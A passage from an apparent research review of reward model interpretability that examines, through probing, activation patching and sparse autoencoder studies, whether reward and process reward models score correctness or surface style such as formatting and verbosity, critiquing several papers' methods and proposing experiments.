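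The exact layer numbers are less certain because the paper doesn't make clear what its patches changed. If a patch replaced every token's hidden state at one layer, all later layers would produce the same result as for the inserted passage, and patching any layer would restore the ranking. The actual patches must therefore have left something unchanged.

### Does preference training act in the middle layers?

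Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used patching to look for the layers where preference training has its effect. The experiment compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly a model favored the preferred response:

Δ = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

He then copied the tuned model's activations into the original model, one of the 16 layers at a time. Δ rose most when he copied the middle layers, and early and late layers had little effect. He also fitted a regression that predicted this rise from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. The regression sets weak coefficients to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero one. Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a narrow band of middle layers.

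If this were also true of reward models, preference training would have most of its effect in layers well after the one where Markdown first becomes decodable. Training might then mainly change how the model combines existing features rather than how it detects them.

However, the evidence for a narrow band is weak. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so Δ rose less for the pairs where the two models differed more at that layer. If the benefit of training were concentrated there, the coefficient should be positive. Patching layer 9 also has an implausibly large average effect of about 160. Because Δ is a difference of logarithms, this would multiply the preferred response's relative probability by e^160. The patch may have disrupted the original model and made some responses extremely improbable, rather than transferring a preference.

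The small effect of late layers is also puzzling. Copying all of the tuned model's hidden states at a late layer into the original model should reproduce most of the tuned model's behavior, because few of the original model's layers remain after that point.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The paper says in one place that the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and in another that it was trained with preference optimisation. Meta used both, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of learning to prefer better responses from those of learning to follow instructions. The comparison also uses the probability of a text rather than a reward, so the result might not apply to reward models even if it held for these two models.

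### An experiment on both properties

Comparing the depths at which style and correctness become readable would require probing for both at every layer of one reward model. Nadaf's library comes closest, since it can trace how the score difference develops across layers for pairs that differ in correctness or verbosity. But the score difference may not show where a property becomes decodable, because a property can be decodable in directions that contribute nothing to the score.

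RM-Bench already contains most of what the experiment needs. Liu and colleagues wrote every correct and incorrect response in the same three styles, so the style label alone does not predict correctness.

At each layer, a researcher would train one probe to separate correct from incorrect responses, a second to separate Markdown from plain text, and a third to separate detailed from concise responses. If each fifth of the prompts were held out in turn, every prompt would be tested once. Pairing each prompt's correct and incorrect responses in one style would give 1,327 comparisons, with a chance level of 50% and a margin of error just under three percentage points.

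Safety results would need separate treatment because "correct" there often means refusing a request. Mathematics and code would also need a baseline that uses length and formatting. The researcher should run the probes on both the last token and an average over all tokens.

Markdown is much easier to detect than a bug, so comparing the layers at which the style and correctness probes first reach 90% accuracy would mostly measure the difference in task difficulty. A fairer comparison uses the first layer at which each probe reaches half of its peak gain over chance. If chance is 50% and the correctness probe peaks at 70%, this is the first layer at which it reaches 60%. Harder style labels, such as politeness or a confident tone, would make the comparison fairer still. Testing each layer's probe on later layers would help show whether an early signal and a late one are the same feature.

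The shape of the curves would then distinguish explanations that are hard to tell apart from scores alone. If correctness in code were clearly decodable in the middle layers and less so at the top, the upper layers would be discarding information that the reward head could have used. If it never rose above the surface baseline, a better linear head on the same model would be unlikely to help. Repeating the probes on the language model that the reward model was trained from would show whether reward training had changed either curve.

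## Do models that grade reasoning steps read the mathematics or the formatting?

Models that grade reasoning steps respond mainly to the mathematics in ordinary worked solutions. Changing a number lowers their scores far more than rewording a sentence. It is much less certain what drives their scores on the long traces of newer reasoning models, which are trained to write out and check their thinking before they answer. Formatting is one possible cause. Mathematics is a good subject for studying this question because researchers can check the answers.

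A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the solutions such a model has to grade. To compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the small mathematical model NuminaMath-7B grouped the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each and correctly got −50. It then added 100 without justification and answered 50. A good process reward model would score the early steps high and that addition low. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B used the same pairing but then tested the method on shorter sums, with remarks such as "Wait, let me check once again".

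### Choosing among five next steps

Dontsov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). At each point in a solution, a language model wrote five candidate next steps. The reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring candidate became the next step. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with this guidance.

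| Language model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard* | | | |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 18.8 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 40 → 54.6 | 17 → 24.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43 → 52.2 | 19 → 21.6 | 10 → 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66 → 68.8 | 30 → 36.4 | 24 → 25.1 |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 → 49.4 | 24 → 41.5 | 15 → 14.0 |
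| gpt-oss-20B | 72 → 70.0 | 47 → 46.1 | 15 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 → 72.8 | 51 → 48.4 | 34 → 29.8 |

Guidance helped every standard model on every benchmark, with relative gains of up to about 75%. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, by up to 14%.

The language models' existing strength may explain part of this pattern. On MATH500, the gain shrinks from 12 points or more for the two weakest standard models to about 3 for the strongest. Qwen3-8B had almost nothing to gain there, since it solved 74% of the problems in one attempt and only 75% in at least one of four attempts. Its loss of about one point on 500 problems is well within the noise.

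DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is more informative, because its unaided score on MATH500 falls between those of standard models that guidance helped. With guidance, it lost almost five points on MATH500 but gained more than 17 on OlympiadBench. Its guided OlympiadBench score exceeded 32%, the share of problems it solved at least once in four unaided attempts. Dontsov and colleagues don't explain this gain, which contradicts their conclusion that guidance consistently fails for reasoning models.

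The reasoning models' unaided scores also look low. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) got 84% on held-out MATH-500 problems from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B by letting it think and choosing one of eight answers. A limit on output length in the Dontsov experiment could explain the difference. Such a limit would hurt reasoning models further if the reward model tended to pick longer steps.

### Predicting the score from each layer

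To find out how the scores arise, Dontsov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each of the reward model's 28 layers to predict the model's score for a step from that layer's hidden state. They used 12,000 steps from each language model and trained the regressions on five sixths of them. They then measured R², the share of the variation in held-out scores that a regression explains. Always predicting the average score would give an R² of about zero.

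R² starts near zero for the standard models and rises only in the second half of the network, while for the reasoning models it exceeds 0.6 from the second layer on. Dontsov and colleagues infer that the reward model grades reasoning traces by shallow pattern matching. That would fit the evidence that formatting is easiest to decode in the early layers of ordinary reward models.

But the probe predicts the reward, not correctness, and activations in an early layer can predict the reward without causing it. A reasoning trace contains tentative ideas, repeated checks and a tidy final answer. Even if the later layers scored these parts differently for sound mathematical reasons, a probe that recognised the parts by their punctuation would still predict the scores well.

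The train-test split could also raise R² for reasoning models. Their traces contain many more steps than standard solutions, so 12,000 steps cover fewer problems. Dontsov and colleagues don't report keeping all steps from one solution on the same side of the split, so R² may partly reflect overlap between the training and test problems.

The low early-layer values for standard models are uncertain for a different reason. Each hidden state has 3,584 entries, and a regression with that many weights overfits when trained on 10,000 reasoning steps unless it penalises large weights. Without that penalty, under textbook assumptions, a layer would get a test R² of about zero even if the best linear predictor could explain 36% of the variation in scores. The early layers may therefore contain more information about the scores of standard solutions than the curve suggests.

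### Fifty features that prefer reasoning traces

Dontsov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and examined layer 15, where the autoencoder explains 73% of the variation in the hidden states. For each of its 32,768 features, they compared the average activation per token, a, on the two kinds of trace:

score = a_reasoning / (a_reasoning + a_standard)

A feature that is equally active on reasoning traces and on the comparison text scores 0.5. Fifty features passed the cutoff of 0.7, which means they were at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces. Ten of them respond to mathematical expressions, terms such as "remainder" and "slope", or the structure of mathematical writing. The other 40 respond to whitespace, Unicode characters, punctuation and similar details.

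This selection almost guarantees a high share of formatting features. Both kinds of model solved the same problems, so their traces share much of the mathematics and differ mostly in presentation. The 80% figure would be more informative if compared with the share of formatting features among those that respond more to standard solutions, or among all features active at that layer.

The type of autoencoder may also matter, because this one analyses one token at a time. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) found that token-level features predicted most properties of a reasoning step about as badly as simple statistical baselines. Features learned from whole steps predicted correctness at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the most common label.

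Dontsov and colleagues compared every set of reasoning traces (three models on three benchmarks) with every set of standard traces (four models on three benchmarks), which gives 108 pairs. They selected features on 72 pairs and validated them on the other 36, but both groups of pairs draw on the same 21 sets of traces. The validation therefore confirms that the features distinguish these traces, but gives little evidence about new models.

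Most importantly, the reward model chooses among five candidate steps that come from the same language model and continue the same trace. A feature that raises or lowers all five scores equally cannot change the choice. Formatting could explain the failure only if it differed among the candidates and affected their scores more than the mathematics did.

Researchers could settle this by subtracting the contributions of the 40 formatting features at layer 15 while the reward model scores the five candidate steps. If formatting misleads the model, the subtraction should change which step ranks first and make the guided solutions more accurate. Subtracting 40 other features of similar strength should do neither. Dontsov and colleagues studied only one reward model, so researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on others.

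### Coherence as a third possibility

A reward model might track whether the text is internally consistent, rather than its style or correctness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on reward models for mathematics by removing the question, swapping it for another, changing its numbers, or cutting steps from the solution.

Of the changes tested, removing the question usually affected the scores least. In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a small process reward model from the company Skywork picked one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Substituting another problem's question lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and removing the second half of the steps lowered it to 64.6%. But a single solution with no selection scored 64.4%, so the reward model added only about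 two points even with its input unchanged.

A weaker language model gives a clearer test. With eight solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Removing the question cut accuracy to 32.2%, losing more than a quarter of the gain, and supplying the wrong question cut it to 24.0%, eliminating the gain. The question therefore matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Even a perfect grader could often work without the question, because a solution usually restates the quantities it uses.

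Changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect on scores, especially on grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence that reward models check consistency. The result also shows that this includes consistency between the solution and the question, because the solution itself stays as coherent as before.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the model family that Dontsov and colleagues probed, and on Skywork's 7B process reward model. GPT-4o made the edits, and both models' scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score.

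| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. For Qwen, these averages suggest nearly the opposite, since its score hardly changes with wording and falls steeply when the mathematics no longer holds. But Qwen misses some errors, and many solutions with a false assumption kept their high scores. The figures for swapped questions are doubtful because they conflict with the paper's text, in which Skywork penalises the swaps heavily and Qwen mostly ignores them. The edits also changed wording rather than whitespace or symbols,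 and were not applied to the long traces on which guidance failed.

Coherence and correctness overlap, since "3 + 4 = 8" violates both. But a solution that carries an early mistake forward consistently is coherent and still wrong, as in the cases where Kim and colleagues' probes favored fluent errors over corrections. Mismatched numbers may also be easy to detect by comparing digits. Changing "three times as many" to "three more than" would be a harder test, because it changes the relation but not the number.

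*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that language models make when translating word problems into formal logic. Some translations reversed a comparison or left out a condition without changing the verdict of the program that solves them. A process reward model with 27 billion parameters separated these faulty translations from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.756. The same base model reached 0.961 when trained to answer "Yes" or "No" about the whole translation.

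Probes on the process reward model's hidden states detected the errors substantially better than its score did. Much of the information about the errors could therefore be decoded from the hidden states but was missing from the score. Singh and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they cannot say which features the score uses.

### Correctness in the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution

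The hidden states of the language model that writes a solution may also show whether its reasoning is correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each solution to a problem from the MATH data set. They compressed each average to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, although the model solves only about 47% of such problems.

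The classifier did about equally well at every layer, including the earliest. Dontsov and colleagues treat early predictability as a sign of superficial processing, which may also be the case here. Averaging over all tokens in an early layer mostly captures which words occur, so the classifier may be picking up only the problem's difficulty or the solution's length.

Difficulty cannot help in choosing among solutions to the same problem, and Guo and colleagues built a reward model for that task from linear layers alone. At each token t, it computes a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1 from the hidden states of all layers, and then takes the weighted average:

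R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The linear model has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. Across three language models and several numbers of candidates, the solutions it selected averaged 57.5% accuracy on MATH, compared with 52.9% for the best conventional reward model. With 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 62.6%, compared with 53.4% for the best alternative. It had an advantage, though, because it was trained on solutions by the same language model to problems from the same data set. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a conventional reward model on similar data, that model still averaged 51.1% on MATH, but it came within a point of the linear model on grade-school problems (88.4% against 89.0%).

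Li and Zhu's small network reads the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B at the end of each reasoning step. On grade-school problems, it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72, depending on which states it read. A network of similar size that read only the text scored 0.52, barely above chance. But the text-only network had to learn language from scratch, so its low score does not mean that the text lacks the information needed to rank solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also reads only text, and it was better at choosing solutions than Li and Zhu's network on the harder benchmarks.

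Reasoning models' traces contain a similar signal. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed hidden states at the points where an intermediate answer appears. The AUROC on MATH was 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that Dontsov and colleagues guided. A probe trained on grade-school problems still reached 0.80 on MATH, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Many of the best probes were linear.

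Some of this signal must come from something other than checking the answer. A probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct with about 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, before the model had stated that answer. Accuracy was 79% at the end.

### Other reasons for misleading step scores

Long traces may be hard to grade step by step even for a grader that ignores formatting. A reasoning model often tries a wrong idea, notices and recovers, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Li and Zhu's results fit this explanation. On MATH-500, their network's AUROC within problems was 0.67 when it read Qwen3-4B's whole trace and 0.88 when it read only the answer written after the thinking had ended. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could be judging individual steps correctly and still steer a reasoning model away from a wrong step that would have helped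 it reach the right answer.

Training labels are another possible cause. A failed solution usually contains many correct steps, so most step labels are positive. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that training on these labels with the standard loss makes models score flawed steps too highly. One overrated step can raise the score of a whole solution, whatever its style.

Length can distort the scores in the other direction. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded reasoning steps and systematically underrated long ones, especially when they contained calculations. This could be a bias against length itself or against the complexity of long calculations.

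Process reward models designed for long traces, such as *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), could help distinguish between these explanations. If such a model's early layers predicted its scores just as well, but its guidance improved reasoning models, early predictability would not be a sign of bad grading. No published study seems to have made that comparison.

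## Does the reward depend on the features that probes find?

The reward depends on at least some of these features. When researchers removed features for politeness, apology or repeated text from a reward model's activations, the reward changed. No published experiment seems to have shown that removing a feature for correctness also changes the reward. When two answers are equally well presented, reward models usually score the correct one higher, so some information about correctness must affect the score, but nobody has yet identified the features that carry it.

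### Decodable but outweighed

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, h = (correctness, style), each either 0 or 1, and the reward is

r = 1·correctness + 2·style

A probe that reads the first entry identifies every correct response. But the model gives a plain correct answer, (1, 0), a reward of 1 and a well-presented wrong answer, (0, 1), a reward of 2. On RM-Bench it would score 100% on Normal, where the styles match, and 0% on Hard, where the wrong answer has the richer style. Changing the weight on correctness to 0 would reduce accuracy on Normal to chance, while changing it to 3 would make the model get every comparison right. The probe would be perfect in all three cases because its training doesn't use the reward.

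A feature can predict the reward without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which two entries always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. Raising the first entry alone would not change the output, but a regression on that entry predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1. Two entries that both track length could mislead a researcher in this way.

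They also tested such predictions on four language models by removing single sparse autoencoder features and measuring the change in the answer's log-probability. Predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a regression. The regression looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token, where many of the features were inactive.

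A reward model's head is linear, so adding a vector Δ to the last-layer hidden state changes the reward by w·Δ. It is harder to choose a Δ that represents only correctness. In the two-entry example, if 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones are well presented, the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and wrong responses is (1, 0.6). Adding this difference to a hidden state raises the reward by 2.2, of which 1.2 comes from style.

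### How late does the score gap appear?

Nadaf applied the reward-lens library to two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. The test data were RewardBench pairs, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. The library's first tool applies the head to the last token's hidden state after each layer ℓ, as if the network ended there:

r_ℓ = w·h_ℓ + b

Nadaf computed the score gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses at every layer, then recorded how far through the network the gap first reached half its final size, on a scale where 1 is the last layer.

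| Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork, the score gap between the two responses forms in the last few of the 32 layers for every kind of pair. The depth at which it forms differs between correctness and verbosity pairs by only 0.02 of the model's total depth, which is less than one layer. Style therefore does not seem to affect the score earlier than correctness does, even though probes can detect Markdown in the first few layers of similar models.

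However, this tool misses anything outside the reward direction. For example, a probe could detect an error at layer 15 that doesn't show up along that direction until layer 29.

The verbosity pairs may not test verbosity either. Nadaf doesn't name the subset they come from, but *RewardBench* (2024) has two subsets of 95 pairs among its chat data, and neither isolates verbosity from quality. In one, the preferred and rejected responses come from two language models chosen because their responses have similar average lengths, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. In the other, they come from a strong model and a weaker one.

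ArmoRM's depths are earlier and vary much more from pair to pair, which Nadaf attributes to its 19 separate heads. But the tool averages the 19 weight vectors instead of combining them based on the prompt, as ArmoRM does. Correctness pairs also have the smallest final gap, 0.02 on average compared with 0.10 for safety pairs. An accidental gap in an early layer can easily exceed half of such a small final gap, which could explain why the depths for correctness are the earliest on average and the most variable.

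### Contribution and causal effect

The second tool splits the score into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers:

r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

Here h_embed is the last token's vector before the first layer, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of the two sublayers in layer ℓ. In both models, the last feed-forward sublayer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Any two of the four kinds of pair shared at least nine of their ten main contributors in Skywork, and six to eight in ArmoRM. Skywork therefore seems to have no separate sublayer for correctness or verbosity. But a single feed-forward sublayer has thousands of neurons, so it could add correctness and verbosity to the reward through different features.

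The third tool is activation patching. Nadaf ran each model on the preferred response, replaced one sublayer's outputs with those from the dispreferred response, and measured the change in the score. Repeating this for all 64 sublayers shows which ones the score depends on.

The sublayers with the largest contributions were not the ones with the largest effects. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. These averages come from one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward sublayer had the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward sublayer changed the score by 30.31.

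Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when a patch changes a late sublayer. This explanation cannot apply to the last feed-forward sublayer, because only a normalisation step and the head come after it. Replacing that sublayer's output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses' scores.

A more likely explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the patch never reaches the last token of the preferred response. The last feed-forward sublayer can affect the score only at that token, because no attention follows it to carry information from other tokens. Patching the sublayer would then have exactly zero effect, however much it contributes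 to the score.

The large effects in the first layer have another cause. That layer's output at each position depends heavily on the token there, so patching it at every position is largely the same as swapping the input. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found very high patching effects at the first layer of a language model for the same reason, and excluded that layer from its conclusions about where the model computes a preference.

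In Nadaf's experiment the swap is also incomplete, because the preferred response's token vectors stay in place. Later layers therefore receive a mixture of two texts whose words don't line up. A complete swap would change the score by the gap between the two responses, which averages 6.4 for Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The observed change of 30.31 is nearly five times as large, so the patch probably disrupted the model.

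Patching one sublayer at a time can also miss effects spread across several. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged hidden states between a language model and its fine-tuned version. Below layer 12, exchanging the states at all token positions had the clearest effect, and exchanging them at only some positions transferred part of that effect.

Nadaf is right to distinguish contribution from causal effect. But patching three pairs in this way gives little evidence of how much the two differ in reward models. It also can't separate the effect of style from that of correctness, because the responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in both. RM-Bench's two sentences about Schrödinger's cat would be a better test because they differ in only one word, so their tokens line up almost perfectly and any effect must come from the error. Markdown is harder to test this way because deleting the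 first asterisk shifts every token after it.

### Directions for verbosity, confidence and hedging

Nadaf's library also builds directions for six concepts. For each concept, it takes pairs of responses, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, averages the differences between their hidden states, and scales the result to a unit vector v. It then calculates the cosine between v and the reward direction, adds multiples of v to the hidden state, and measures how steeply the reward rises. The table shows the results for Skywork, and the last column gives the slope divided by the cosine.

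| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet both align with the reward. If the two directions represented only what their names describe, a reward that rose with one should fall with the other, so they must share something else. Perhaps the examples with each quality are also more elaborate or better written than the examples without it. Whatever they share could account for most of each of the six cosines. Verbosity aligns with the reward slightly more than helpfulness does, but the gap of 0.033 is small by comparison and may not mean that Skywork rewards length over substance.

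The slopes look like causal confirmation, since Nadaf obtained them by changing the hidden state. However, the library by default both extracts the directions and adds them at the final layer. Adding αv there changes the reward by

α(w·v) = α‖w‖cos(v, w)

so the slope is simply the cosine multiplied by the length of w. The nearly constant ratio of about 2.9 is what this formula predicts, with small deviations that the final normalisation could cause. The straight lines that Nadaf reports for Skywork also follow from the formula, and so they are not evidence that the model represents agreement or verbosity linearly. Adding the directions at a middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then amplify, ignore or reverse the change.

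Nadaf's own tests on whole texts suggest the opposite. Skywork gave lower scores to longer or more confident versions of the same content, although these tests used only three pairs for length and two for confidence.

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, so the concept directions are not random. But this comparison is weak, because almost any systematic difference between responses might align with the reward more than that. A better control would be directions built from the same pairs with the "with" and "without" labels shuffled.

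Random directions are a more useful control when researchers change the hidden states before the last layer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), researchers subtracted a direction for a bias from the hidden states at every layer of several language models. This reversed 7% to 20% of the answers that the bias had changed, while subtracting random directions of the same strength reversed under 5%.

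A direction that has an effect may still not be specific to one feature. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a linear classifier can separate flattering agreement from factual agreement in a language model's hidden states. But steering with a direction computed from both kinds of agreement did not seem to affect one more than the other. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement on substance and penalises flattery, but a test of a single agreement direction cannot show this.

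The six concepts do not include correctness, so the analysis's closest comparison of style with correctness is between verbosity and helpfulness. The closest experiment that intervened on correctness used a language model rather than a reward model. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, including using the weights of a successful probe, and added each direction to the model's hidden states while it wrote its answer. None consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions, although the tests were small.

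This failure doesn't show that the language model ignored those directions, because a signal that means "this is correct" can't supply an answer the model hasn't worked out. A reward model would be easier to test because its input already contains the answer it scores. If the score depends on a correctness direction, moving the hidden state along that direction should raise the score.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

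At the final layer, how much a sparse autoencoder feature adds to the score follows from its dot product with w. Nadaf's library can calculate this, but the analysis has only been proposed so far. At earlier layers, researchers have to remove a feature and rerun the rest of the model to measure its effect on the score.

Three projects have used sparse autoencoders to look for features that matter to a reward. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied an existing reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a new one, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built another in *SparseRM*. *SAFER* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, but to look for safety features.

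| Feature | What it concerns | Intervention | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Hedging or missing content | Removal raised the reward | Riggs and Brinkmann |
| Repeated text | Style | Removal closed most of the gap | Riggs and Brinkmann |
| Web addresses | Mostly form | Removal left a gap | Riggs and Brinkmann |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Politeness | Removal lowered the reward | Riggs and Brinkmann |
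| "You're right. I'm wrong." | Tone | Removal lowered the reward | Riggs and Brinkmann |
| Calculations and programming | Topic | None | SARM |
| Derogatory and offensive text | Tone and content | None | SARM |
| Safety | Content | Changed weight in the head | SARM |
| Negation or disagreement | Wording or content | None | SparseRM |
| Wrong or untrue remarks | Possibly correctness | None | SparseRM |

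### Removing features from an older reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model was built on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and trained on Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. They trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and chose the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps. They used a gradient-based estimate to pick out 300 promising features, then removed these one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

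The tests were small but well designed. To test the features for repeated text, Riggs and Brinkmann used five questions and several ways of repeating the answer. Removing the features changed the reward most for exact repetitions, slightly for paraphrases and not at all for answers without repetition. The reward therefore depended on these features, which were fairly specific to repetition.

Some of the reported effects on reward are hard to justify. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that Paris is France's capital raised its reward considerably, and an answer with fake web addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. A reader of the post counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response had an "https://" link and 199 in which only the preferred response did.

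Removing the features rarely eliminated a whole effect. The penalty for web addresses remained even without the five main features for them. Three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" explained only part of the bonus for those phrases. Other features, perhaps at other layers, must account for the rest.

Riggs and Brinkmann also mention features for staying on topic and for correct grammar, but they report no feature that distinguishes true answers from false ones. This may be partly because they chose pairs with large score gaps, which tend to come from obvious differences rather than subtle errors. They also acknowledge that the model was weak. Newer reward models may depend on quite different features.

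### A reward built from features

SARM makes the link between features and reward explicit. Zhang and colleagues cut a Llama 3 model at about half its depth, passed the last token's hidden state through an autoencoder's encoder, and trained a linear head on the result:

r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight in the head, so any active feature with a nonzero weight affects the reward by construction. The meanings of the features are uncertain. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most.

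Two features have descriptions that mention calculation, and both have positive weights. They seem to respond to the presence of mathematics rather than its correctness. One was active on two listed heat calculations, apparently for the same problem, that end in 2,496 and 2,508 joules. The second result fits exactly 50 grams of water warmed by 12 degrees, at a specific heat of 4.18 joules per gram per degree, so the first is probably an error.

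Some descriptions also seem to claim more than the example texts support. The texts for a feature called "ethical considerations" include a polite stock closing line that invites further questions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) add a profanity feature in the published version of the paper, and one of the feature's two example texts is a sentence about deciding to stop swearing, so the feature evidently responds to the topic as well as the tone. Neither version describes a feature that concerns length or Markdown.

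In the one intervention, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses in RM-Bench and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the change could affect only responses in which the feature was active. The result therefore shows where the feature is active, which is useful evidence that it is specific to safety. But the comparison group combined rejected safety responses with all responses on other subjects, so a shift among the rejected safety responses would have been hard to see.

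SARM also gives indirect evidence about which layers matter, since it discards every layer above the autoencoder. In versions built on a 28-layer Llama model, the factuality score on RewardBench 2 was 37.3 with the autoencoder at layer 7, 55.6 at layer 14 and 58.6 at layer 21. Judging facts apparently requires the middle layers but not the last ones.

### Latents on TruthfulQA

SparseRM comes closest to a correctness feature. Sun and colleagues point out that SparseRM and SARM are new reward models, not attempts to correct existing ones. Neither therefore shows what an existing model's score depends on.

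Liu and colleagues took pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and ran them through a frozen chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it. For each autoencoder feature, which they call a latent, they compared how often it was active at the last token of true and false answers. They kept the 128 latents most skewed toward true answers and the 128 most skewed toward false ones. They then measured how far the hidden state extends along each latent's direction and trained a small network to turn these measurements into a score. The network scored the true answer higher in 93.6% of test pairs.

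The paper lists four of the ten most prominent latents as directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. According to automatic descriptions, these respond to concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking or fooling, and wrong or untrue remarks. Only the last is plainly about correctness. Negation may simply be common in true answers to questions that contain a misconception. In one of the paper's examples, the true answer declines to comment on the square root of a banana, and the false one confidently gives 42.

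The choice of latents also had a fairly small effect on accuracy. SparseRM reached 93.6% with the selected latents and 90.7% with random directions in their place, while the full hidden state also gave 93.6%. Most of the information that separates true from false answers is therefore available without the selected latents. Some of the accuracy could also come from questions that appear in both the training and test sets, since Liu and colleagues made about 2,500 pairs from TruthfulQA's 817 questions and do not report keeping all pairs from a question in the same set.

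The SparseRM paper did not remove or change any single latent. Removing the direction for untrue remarks and the direction for negation, one at a time, would show whether SparseRM's score depends on either. Repeating these removals on true answers without a negation and false answers with one would show whether the direction for untrue remarks tracks truth or only the usual wording of a denial.

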